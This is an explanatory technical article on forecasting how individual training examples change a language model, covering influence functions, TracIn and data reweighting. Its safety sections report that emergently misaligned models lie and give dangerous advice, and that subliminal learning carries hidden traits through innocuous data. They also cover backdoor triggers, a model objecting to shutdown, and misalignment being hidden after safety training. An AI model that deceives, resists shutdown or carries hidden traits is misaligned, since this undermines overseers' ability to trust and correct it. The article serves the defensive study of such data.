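# Filtering Training Data by Forecasting How Each Example Would Change the Model

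## Forecasting what an example will teach before training on it

Developers mostly choose a language model's training examples by their appearance, discarding duplicates, spam, and text that a classifier marks as toxic or dangerous. Another approach is to estimate, before training, how each example would change the model, and to keep, drop, reweight or edit it accordingly. Such a procedure is an admission filter, and the model that would train on the example is the learner. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because some data that look harmless make a model deceptive, malicious or easier to misuse, and may also teach it something its developers want.

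### How one example changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its parameters θ, often billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts an example z. The gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving the parameters a small step the other way:

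θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Take a model with a single parameter that predicts y as θx, and let θ = 1. On the example x = 2, y = 4, it predicts 2, so the squared error is 4 and the gradient is −8. With η = 0.05, the update moves θ to 1.4, and the error falls to 1.44. The update also changes the prediction for x = 10 from 10 to 14, although the example contained nothing about x = 10. An admission filter has to predict such side effects in a network with billions of parameters. Prediction is harder still in real training because each update combines the gradients of a batch of examples, and common optimisers also carry over running averages of earlier gradients.

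Developers take these steps in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict very large amounts of general text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models with a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers and code. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on prompts paired with the answers it should give. The larger Olmo 3 model used about 2.25 million of these prompts.

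*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a model by freezing each original weight matrix W and training two thin matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but does worse once the data exceed what the added matrices can store. LoRA is therefore convenient for experiments that need dozens of fine-tuned copies of one model.

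### The quantity a filter has to estimate

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, supply a notation for the effect of training data. Each example i in a pool has a data weight wᵢ, which multiplies its loss during training; a weight of zero leaves the example out. The learning algorithm A turns the full list of weights w into a trained model A(w). A behaviour measure φ then turns that model into one number, for instance the share of its answers to a set of test questions that are malicious. The counterfactual effect of example i is the difference it makes to that number:

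Δᵢ = φ(A(w with wᵢ = 1)) − φ(A(w with wᵢ = 0))

If φ is the share of malicious answers, a positive Δᵢ is a reason to refuse the example. If φ is instead the model's loss on a fixed set of malicious answers, a negative Δᵢ is a reason to refuse it, because a lower loss means the model is more likely to give those answers.

The definition leaves several choices open. A covers everything about training apart from the data weights, including the random starting point and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. Researchers must either average over many runs or fix the randomness and study one run. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, add that an effect has no definite value until someone specifies the behaviour, the change to the data and the training that follows. They used a simple image classifier, small enough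 for accurate reference calculations, and ranked training examples by their effect after a single update. Following the effect over five updates barely changed the ranking, but a ranking based on how the classifier would respond if it were fully re-optimised was almost uncorrelated with the first. Researchers therefore need to specify the horizon, meaning the number of later updates over which they follow an example's effect, as part of the question.

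Measuring Δᵢ directly takes one extra training run per example. One supervised fine-tuning run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model used 256 GPUs for 36 hours. At Ettinger and colleagues' price of two dollars per GPU-hour, a run costs about $18,400, and a separate run for each of the 2.25 million examples would cost more than $41 billion. Those runs would take roughly 2,300 years on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. The results would also be noisy, because leave-one-out effects are highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026, *Under the Influence*). A trustworthy figure for one example would therefore need several runs.

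### The parts of an admission filter

Practical filters replace the retraining with an estimate. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight GPUs, and their filter shows the four pieces that any such procedure needs:

| Piece | Role | In the filter of Reddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate example | The item to admit or refuse | Each prompt and answer in Tulu 3, an open fine-tuning dataset |
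| Behaviour measure | The number that stands for the behaviour of interest | The model's tendency towards 43,469 unsafe answers from a safety dataset |
| Forecast | The estimated effect of the candidate on that number | How closely the candidate's gradient aligns with the gradients of the unsafe answers |
| Admission rule | The step from forecast to decision | Drop the 20% of candidates with the highest scores |

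They computed the gradients on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then trained larger models on the data that remained after filtering. The small model served as a proxy model, standing in for the larger ones to save compute.

Each part of the method can fail even when the others work. Li and colleagues found that the usual measure of behaviour, the loss on a chosen answer, can miss the examples that matter for the target behaviour, no matter how accurately one estimates each example's effect on that loss. A rule that removes a fixed share of the data, such as 20%, does so even when nothing in the dataset is harmful. Judging examples one at a time can also miss harmful ones. If a dataset contains two copies of a harmful example, removing either copy alone may change almost nothing, so both will look harmless.

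Many of the methods for making this forecast come from training data attribution, which estimates which training examples caused a behaviour, usually after the behaviour has appeared. *CUPID* (2025), a paper on selecting data for robots, formulates both problems. Attribution concerns how performance would change if an example were removed from the training set, while admission concerns how it would change if a new example were added. The formulas are nearly mirror images, but attribution starts with a trained model, and Sindlinger and colleagues define the scores at its final parameters. At admission, the learner has not yet trained on the candidates, and gradients at its starting parameters describe the first update well but may describe the thousandth badly.

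Many methods get around this by first training a model on similar data, often a proxy or an early version of the learner, and using it to make the forecast. This keeps bad data out of the expensive final run, but it assumes that the learner will respond as the earlier model did. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attempts the stricter task of predicting the outcome before anyone has trained the target model on the dataset. It argues that an audit after training finds a misaligned model only once it exists, and that repeated safety training afterwards may teach the model to hide the misalignment.

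### Why an example's look may not reveal its lesson

Forecasting is worth the effort only because a careful reader cannot always tell what an example teaches. Readers often can when the text is openly abusive. It is harder when training on an example shifts the model towards unwanted behaviour that the example does not display. Such a shift is a misaligned lesson even if the example looks harmless.

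The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. When the researchers then asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training data (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original team had selected for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions that it had registered in advance. The lower figure is the fairer measure of how widely the behaviour had spread.

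The experiment included two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The effect of training on the insecure code therefore depended on the request, and Betley and colleagues suggested that what mattered was whether the answer implied malicious intent. Neither a scanner for security flaws nor a toxicity classifier would separate the two insecure datasets, because the scanner would reject both and the classifier would admit both.

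Later work found the contrast to be less clear. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and found almost no misaligned answers to the plain test questions, but 7.1% of answers were misaligned when they wrapped the questions in wording that resembled the training requests. The corresponding rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) draws on further replications and treats the contrast with the educational control as a matter of degree.

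Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to the plain questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%. With such a mixture, a filter that measured behaviour only on the plain questions would find almost no harm in the code, even if its forecasts were perfect.

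What an example teaches also depends on the model being trained. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits that pattern, reporting that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models became less aligned after training on insecure code. The size threshold is probably not sharp, since Reddy and colleagues collected clearly misaligned answers from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model after the same kind of fine-tuning. Still, a small proxy model may show no sign of what a large model would learn from the same example.

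Gradients can carry some of the information that the text lacks. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of insecure and secure examples with those of the misaligned answers. In the Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time (chance is 50%). In a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%. But both models had already been trained on the insecure code, and the misaligned answers were their own. The method therefore succeeded at attribution, but it remains unclear whether the examples could have been separated this way before training.

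In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data contain no visible flaw, whereas an expert can see that insecure code is flawed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to have some trait, such as a love of cats. They ask it for something unrelated, typically sequences of numbers, and delete any output that refers to the trait. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining outputs, without the instruction. The student then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), where the traits included favourite colours, students often moved towards related traits as well. Schreiber and Goldstein cite the work of Cloud and colleagues as evidence that misalignment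 can also pass from teacher to student.

The transfer works when teacher and student share a base model, so what the numbers teach depends on the parameters of the model trained on them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reviews two findings that suggest a filter might catch such data. Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the transfer to the few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have predicted different tokens, and excluding these positions from training mostly removed it. Hu and colleagues recovered a teacher's trait from the number data by searching for a prompt that would account for the numbers. Both methods use a model to examine the data, since a person reading the numbers would see no sign of the trait.

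### Refusing one lesson and keeping another

Whether a filter can refuse a misaligned lesson and keep a useful one depends partly on whether the two come from different examples. In emergent misalignment, they come from the same ones. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout fine-tuning and found that the last copy without significant misalignment had, on average, already acquired 93% of the skill that the data taught. The skill was writing insecure code, which isn't useful in itself, so the 93% only measures progress on the task. Dropping the examples would have prevented both the skill and the misalignment, while training on them more briefly kept most of the skill and avoided significant misalignment. That favours filters that can lower an example's weight or edit it over filters that can only accept or reject it.

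Testing a filter requires training a model on the filtered data and measuring both the unwanted behaviour and the abilities the data are meant to teach. It also requires comparing that model with one trained after removing the same number of examples at random, since a smaller dataset can by itself change both measures.

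## Influence functions: estimating one example's effect from gradients and curvature

An influence function estimates an example's counterfactual effect without retraining the model. Statisticians have used the idea since the 1970s to find how far a single observation moves a fitted result, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks. The calculation uses the gradients described above and the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move.

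### Deriving the estimate

Suppose a model has trained on N examples and reached the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

Now add a candidate z with a small weight ε and minimise again. The new optimum, θ(ε), minimises J(θ) + ε ℓ(z; θ). At ε = 0 the candidate is absent and the optimum is θ*. At ε = 1/N the candidate counts as much as any other example. Because the gradient is zero at a minimum, every value of ε satisfies

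∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z; θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this equation with respect to ε, then set ε to zero. The first term becomes H · dθ/dε, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ*. The second term becomes ∇ℓ(z; θ*), since everything else in it still carries a factor of ε. Rearranging gives the rate at which the optimum moves:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ*)

The chain rule converts this movement into a change in the behaviour measure φ:

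dφ/dε = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ*)

This derivative is the influence of z on φ. Multiplying it by 1/N gives the forecast effect of adding z to the data, and multiplying it by −1/N gives the forecast effect of removing z if it is already there.

The factor on the right is the candidate's gradient, which gives its pull on each parameter. This gradient is large when the model predicts the candidate badly, so outliers tend to receive large scores. The inverse Hessian adjusts the pull for what Koh and Liang describe as the resistance of the other training examples. The candidate shifts the parameters only a little in directions that would sharply raise the loss on those examples, and much further in directions where that loss is nearly flat. The gradient of φ then picks out the part of the shift that affects the behaviour. The minus sign appears because training moves parameters against the gradient.

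Without the inverse Hessian, the formula reduces to a dot product of two gradients. Reddy and colleagues dropped the inverse Hessian in their filter because they only needed to rank the examples.

### A worked example

As an example, suppose the learner estimates the mean of its training data, which are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Its only parameter, θ, is its estimate, and its loss on a number z is (θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at θ* = 2. The candidate example is the number 6.

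At θ* the candidate's gradient is 2(2 − 6) = −8. The second derivative of the average loss is 2, so the inverse Hessian is 1/2. The optimum therefore moves at a rate of −(1/2)(−8) = 4 per unit of ε, and with ε = 1/3 the forecast shift is 4/3. The true shift is 1, because the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6 is 3.

The forecast overshoots because it extends a straight line from ε = 0. The exact shift for a weight of ε is 4ε/(1 + ε), but the influence function estimates it as 4ε. As the guess moves towards 6, the candidate's gradient shrinks in magnitude, from −8 at θ = 2 to −6 at θ = 3, but the formula holds it at −8. With N training examples, the forecast is too large by a factor of (N + 1)/N, which is an overestimate of a third in this case and a tenth of a percent with a thousand examples.

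In the same example, attribution starts with a model already trained on 1, 2, 3 and 6, so θ* = 3, and estimates the effect of removing the 6. The influence function predicts that the guess would fall by 3/4. The true change is again 1, so the forecast is too low here, whereas it was too high at admission.

Approximating the behaviour measure φ with a straight line can add further error. If φ is the squared error on a test value of 5, its gradient at θ* is −6, so the forecast change in φ is −6 × 4/3 = −8. The squared error actually falls from 9 to 4, a change of −5. Even with the correct shift of 1, the straight-line forecast would have been −6.

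### Reaching models with billions of parameters

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too many to store, let alone invert. If the network has not reached a minimum, H may not have an inverse. Researchers usually replace H with G + λI. The Gauss–Newton matrix G is the curvature the loss would have if the network's outputs changed linearly with its parameters, and for the usual losses it is never negative in any direction. The damping term λI adds a little positive curvature in every direction, which guarantees that G + λI has an inverse.

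A filter usually has one behaviour measure and very many candidates, so it can avoid most of the computation by calculating v = (G + λI)⁻¹∇φ once and then taking the dot product of v with each candidate's gradient. Koh and Liang approximated v with an iterative method called LiSSA, which often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced the iteration with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) and applied it to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Before that, the largest model anyone had computed influence functions for had 300 million parameters.

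EK-FAC approximates a layer's curvature matrix using two much smaller matrices. A layer with M inputs and P outputs has MP weights, so its full curvature matrix has MP rows and MP columns. But for a single token, the gradient of those weights is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC therefore uses an M × M matrix describing how the inputs vary together and a P × P matrix describing the same for the output gradients. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, these hold about 34 million numbers in total, compared with 280 trillion in the full matrix. Inverting the approximation only requires inverting the two small matrices.

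This shortcut assumes that layers do not interact and that a layer's inputs vary independently of its output gradients. The eigenvalue correction relaxes the second assumption by using actual gradients to measure the curvature along each of the MP directions that the two small matrices define. The extra memory is M/P + P/M + 1 times the size of the layer's weights, or three times for a square layer. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues reduced the memory needed by also splitting the curvature within each layer into separate blocks. For simplicity, they left out the attention layers and analysed only the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters.

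The candidates' gradients then require the most compute. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much as pretraining. To spread this computation over many behaviours, Grosse and colleagues compressed the vector v for each behaviour until hundreds of them fitted in memory, then scored each training sequence against all of them at once. They scanned at least 10 million sequences. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC. At that rate, scoring the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 would take about 300 hours.

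Other methods compress the candidates' gradients so that a developer can store and reuse them for each new behaviour measure. *TRAK* (2023), by Park, Georgiev and colleagues, multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random numbers, which reduces it from millions of entries to a few thousand or fewer. With high probability, this roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. TRAK then treats the network as a linear function of its parameters near the trained values, estimates the curvature from the shortened gradients, and averages the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data. On an image task and a language task, TRAK was as accurate as a method that trains thousands of models, and 100 to 1,000 times faster.

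*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) examines TRAK's approximations separately and finds that linearising the model preserves much of the ranking of examples. Projecting the gradients to too few entries can make the ranking less accurate. TRAK agreed with the reference ranking on the most positively influential example 68% of the time when the projected gradients had 1,350 entries, but only 26% of the time when they had 450.

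Reducing each gradient of an 8-billion-parameter language model to about 4,000 numbers would take a 128-terabyte random matrix. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) presents LoGra, a method that cuts this to about one gigabyte. Like EK-FAC, LoGra uses the fact that a layer's gradient is built from its inputs and the gradients at its outputs. It projects these two sets of vectors separately and multiplies the shortened vectors together, so it never forms the full gradient.

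In a test on Llama 3 8B with a billion tokens of training text and one A100 GPU, EK-FAC scored 12.2 pairs of training and test sequences per second. At that rate, scoring the text against 256 test sequences would have taken 11,300 GPU-hours. LoGra scored about 79,000 pairs per second once it had stored the gradients. At the measured speeds, storing them takes about 59 hours and the comparisons take less than two. LoGra needed more disk space, 3.5 terabytes compared with 89 gigabytes for EK-FAC.

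*LoRIF* (2026) reduces the storage further by keeping only a low-rank approximation of each projected gradient. In the version that Reddy and colleagues adapted, a layer's 32 by 32 matrix, which has 1,024 numbers, becomes two vectors with a total of 64. LoRIF matched or nearly matched LoGra's accuracy with an eighth to a ninth of the storage.

### Testing the scores against retraining

High-scoring examples can look convincing even when the scores are wrong, so researchers check the scores by retraining. Koh and Liang removed single examples from a set of handwritten digits and retrained a logistic regression classifier each time. For the 500 examples with the largest estimated influence on one test image, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. Logistic regression is an easy case because its loss has a single minimum with standard regularisation.

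For neural networks, the usual test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. It measures how well the scores predict the results of training on different subsets of the data:

1. Draw random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training set, typically half its size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its behaviour measure, φ(S₁), …, φ(Sₘ).
3. Predict each result by adding up the scores τᵢ of the examples in that subset.
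4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the results.

LDS = ρ( {φ(Sⱼ)}, {Σ_{i in Sⱼ} τᵢ} )

A value of 1 means that the scores rank the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means that they give no information about the order. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets and trained five models on each to average out the randomness of training, for a total of 500 models per dataset.

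The values are low for language models. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on subsets of four instruction datasets, including SafeRLHF, in which every answer is labeled safe or unsafe.

| Method | Basis of the score | LDS, average of four datasets | LDS, SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
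| TracIn | Dot product of gradients | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| LoGra | Projected gradients with curvature | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| TF-IDF | Shared words | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| GTE-Small | Similarity of general text embeddings | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| AirRep | Text embeddings trained to predict retraining results | 0.26 | 0.46 |

Curvature clearly helped, since LoGra beat the plain dot product on all four datasets. On the safety dataset, SafeRLHF, however, LoGra did no better than a small off-the-shelf model that compares texts by meaning. SafeRLHF favours methods that read the text, because many of its unsafe answers are openly unsafe, so this result is weak evidence about data whose harm is hidden. AirRep, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, scored highest, but to train it they first had to fine-tune the small model on 10,000 different subsets.

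The LDS also assumes that the effects of single examples add up, so it cannot measure whether a method detects two examples that matter only together. A method can also rank random halves of a dataset fairly well but miss the few examples that a filter most needs to catch. Choe and colleagues therefore ran a second check, in which they removed the examples that each method ranked highest, retrained, and measured how much the output changed. Across the two checks, on two image classifiers and GPT-2, LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than the gradient dot product and similarity between the model's internal representations.

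### The dispute over neural networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. A neural network's loss has many minima, the one that training approaches depends on the initial weights, and developers usually stop training before reaching it. In 2020, Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates for deep networks with the results of retraining and called the estimates fragile. Their accuracy varied with the network's width and depth, the strength of regularisation, the method of inverting the Hessian and the choice of test example.

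Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found the same mismatch, but they argue that most of it arises because influence functions estimate something other than the result of leave-one-out retraining. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum, whereas an influence function describes the area around the current one. Damping also keeps the parameters near their current values. And if training stopped early, retraining gives the model more time to learn from all the other examples, an effect unrelated to the removed example. Errors from the linear approximation and the inexact inverse were at least ten times smaller in most of their networks.

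They therefore defined the quantity that influence functions do estimate, the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained parameters θˢ, gives the candidate a weight ε, and minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + ε ℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here Dᵢ measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from the trained model's prediction. A positive ε makes the model fit the candidate and a negative ε makes it forget the candidate, in both cases while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

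The correlations between influence estimates and the measured change in test loss, on handwritten digits, show how much the choice of target matters:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

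Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 examples per network, so the individual figures in the retraining columns are imprecise, but the difference between those columns and the last one is too large to be noise. They conclude that influence functions remain useful for tasks that do not require an exact match with retraining, such as finding mislabelled examples.

An admission filter depends more heavily on that match because its purpose is to forecast what a training run will do. The proximal objective resembles a brief, cautious update to a finished model, but a model that trains on the candidate example early in a long run is not limited to small changes. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC only against the proximal objective, where it did about as well as LiSSA and better than a gradient dot product. They expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations of a model's internal workings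 during training. If learning something misaligned involves such a reorganisation, a more accurate inverse Hessian will not reveal it.

Bae and colleagues also found that the error from the linear approximation rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data. This matters for a filter that drops a fifth of its dataset based on scores for single examples.

Averaging over several models can remove some of the weakness. TRAK's formula for one model is essentially an influence function with Gauss–Newton curvature, and Park and colleagues average the results across models to smooth out differences caused by the random seed. On their tests, TRAK predicted the results of retraining far better than earlier influence estimates did. Another remedy is to differentiate through the training run itself, as metagradients do, which removes the need to assume that the model is at a minimum.

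### Wording and meaning

Influence scores can also favour examples that share words with the test answer over examples that share its meaning. Kowal and colleagues trace part of the problem to measuring behaviour by the loss on a single answer, because that loss covers every token, including those unrelated to the behaviour. They cite earlier work in which simple word matching rivalled influence methods at finding the source of a fact.

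The kind of training text that most influences an answer can change with model size. Grosse and colleagues searched for the training sequences that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 sequences shared short phrases with the answer but had little or nothing to do with its subject. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. These sequences had few words in common with the answer but shared its theme of wanting to go on existing. A filter that relies on a small proxy model may therefore score examples by shared phrases when their effect on the larger model would depend on their theme.

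Even in the large models, a training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Reversing the order reduced the influence to nearly zero.

A partial remedy is to measure behaviour over many answers, so that the wording of any one matters less. Reddy and colleagues used more than 43,000 answers. Kowal and colleagues instead replace the answer's loss with a direction in the model's activations that represents the trait. A related problem is that outliers with very large gradients top every list. Choe and colleagues address this by dividing each example's score by a measure of its influence on itself.

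They also warn that an odd-looking result may be correct, since an example with no visible connection to an answer may still have made that answer more likely. The number sequences in subliminal learning are data of this kind. Only retraining can distinguish a hidden cause from an error in the estimate.

### Negative results on language models

The most direct challenge to influence functions comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral chat models of about 7 billion parameters with LoRA and tested whether influence scores could find the harmful examples in a mixture. They compared two curvature-based estimates, LiSSA and the faster DataInf, with a plain gradient dot product and with RepSim, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts.

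With 20 harmful and 20 benign examples, the three gradient methods usually ranked a harmful example first for a harmful answer (92.5% to 95% of the time on Llama 2). With 20 harmful and 230 benign examples, they did so at most 7.3% of the time, while RepSim did so 97.7% of the time. For one answer that explained how to commit insider trading, DataInf gave the highest score to an example about recycling paper.

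The same pattern appeared when the researchers planted backdoors, which are phrases that switch on harmful behaviour. On Llama 2, RepSim found a matching example every time. The gradient methods did so 72% to 73% of the time with one such phrase in the data and 26% to 43% of the time with five.

Li and colleagues offer three explanations. Damping may outweigh the curvature, which would leave little more than a gradient dot product and would explain why the methods with and without curvature performed so similarly. Gradients may also be unreliable near the end of fine-tuning. The third explanation, and the most fundamental, is that the size of a parameter change is a poor guide to how behaviour changes. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on benign data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose to 91% with the harmful data and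 stayed below 1% with the benign data.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. Two parameter changes of equal size can point in different directions, and the formula accounts for direction by multiplying the change by the gradient of φ. The comparison would be evidence against a method that scored examples only by how far the parameters move.

Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, and they judged scores by whether the examples picked came from the expected category, without removing those examples and retraining. This favours RepSim because texts in the same category tend to have similar representations, whether or not one influenced the other. When Choe and colleagues tested methods by retraining, representation similarity did worse than LoGra and EK-FAC.

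For the harmful mixture, though, the categories are a reasonable guide to which examples caused the harmful behavior. Fine-tuning on the benign examples alone left Llama 2 almost as safe as before, and adding the 20 harmful ones raised the success rate of harmful requests to about 90%. The gradient methods missed examples that, as a group, had clearly caused this increase. One possible reason is that the loss on a full answer also depends on its format, so a benign list of numbered steps can score highly for a harmful one. RepSim also missed many of the harmful examples, with only about half of them in its top 20 on Llama 2 and 16% on Mistral.

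Kowal and colleagues later used EK-FAC on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and did retrain it. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced malicious behaviour on all four of their datasets. But half of each dataset was misaligned, and the methods that need less compute had also worked at that proportion for Li and colleagues. No one has yet shown that EK-FAC can find harmful examples when they are rare, as they would be in most data a developer wants to filter.

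## Looking one or a few updates ahead during training

Influence functions assume that the model has finished training. An admission filter can avoid this assumption by running during training. Before each update, it uses the learner's current state to estimate how each candidate example would change the behaviour measure φ over the next one or few updates.

### Forecasting a single update

Suppose the learner takes one step of gradient descent on a candidate z, moving its parameters from θ to θ′. If the step is small, the change in φ is roughly the gradient of φ times the movement of the parameters:

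φ(θ′) − φ(θ) ≈ −η ∇φ(θ) · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

The update lowers φ if the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposite ones. When φ is the loss on a set of malicious answers, a large positive dot product is a reason to reject the candidate. In a batch of b examples, each contributes 1/b of the change in φ it would cause alone.

Consider again the model that predicts y as θx, with θ = 1, and the example x = 2, y = 4, whose gradient is −8. Let φ be the squared error on x = 10, y = 20. At θ = 1, φ is 100 and its gradient is −200. With η = 0.05, the forecast change in φ is −0.05 × (−200) × (−8) = −80. The true change is −64, because the gradient of φ shrinks as θ moves. With η = 0.005, the forecast is −8 and the true change is −7.84, so the error falls from 25% to 2%.

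### TracIn: adding up the updates

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which adds up these forecasts over a whole training run. An example's score is the sum of η∇φ · ∇ℓ(z) over every update that used it, so a positive score means the example lowered φ. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the forecasts for single updates had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss.

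Revisiting every update is impractical in a long run, so the usual version of TracIn uses k saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

TracInCP(z) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇φ(θᵢ) · ∇ℓ(z; θᵢ), for i = 1, …, k

Pruthi and colleagues point out that this sum also applies to an example outside the training set, where it estimates the effect the example would have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint. A developer can therefore use the sum to decide whether to admit a new example, as long as checkpoints are available from an earlier run or a proxy model.

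TracIn's scores depend on which checkpoints it uses. Gradients are small late in training, and a single checkpoint from the middle of the run matched the full TracIn scores better than the last one did. In an image dataset where 10% of the labels were deliberately wrong, TracIn found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more of the mislabelled trucks with a later one.

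TracIn also counts each update's effect in full, even if later updates reverse it. This may be one reason it predicted retraining results poorly in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

### Turning forecasts into data weights

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, use the one-step forecast to set a data weight for every example in a batch. Here φ is the loss on a small validation set with trusted labels, so the aim is to lower it. At each update, their algorithm does the following:

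1. Set the weight of every example in the batch to zero.
2. Compute how φ after the update would change if each weight rose slightly. This is the one-step forecast.
3. Move the weights one step in the direction that lowers φ, and reset any negative weight to zero.
4. Divide the weights by their sum, then update the model on the weighted batch.

If three examples have dot products of 3, 1 and −2 with the validation gradient, their weights become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If every dot product is negative, all the weights are zero and the batch contributes nothing to the model's update.

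The method made training much more robust to wrong labels, but simpler methods achieved much of the same gain. With 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 (a set of small images in ten classes) changed at random, ordinary training reached 68.0% accuracy and the learned weights reached 86.9%. Random weights, which require no forecast, reached 86.1%.

The forecast mattered more when all the wrong labels named the same class. Random weights then reached 69.5% accuracy, and learned weights reached 86.7%. Stopping ordinary training early and fine-tuning on the same 100 trusted images came close, at 85.2%. The gap between those two methods was larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes (59.3% for learned weights against 55.2%). The reweighting roughly tripled training time.

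### Choosing examples within each batch

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *GREATS*, keep or drop whole examples and bring the cost close to that of ordinary training. At each update, GREATS draws a batch, scores every example with the one-step forecast and admits the best one. It then lowers the scores of the remaining examples according to how similar their gradients are to those already admitted, and repeats until it has filled its quota:

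score(z) = η ∇φ · ∇ℓ(z) − η² Σ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H ∇ℓ(z′), summed over the admitted examples z′

The second term discourages selecting near-duplicates. GREATS replaces H, the Hessian of φ, with the identity matrix to save computation. If the gradients are of similar size, the second term is then about η times as large as the score. At a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.00001, it could do little more than break near-ties.

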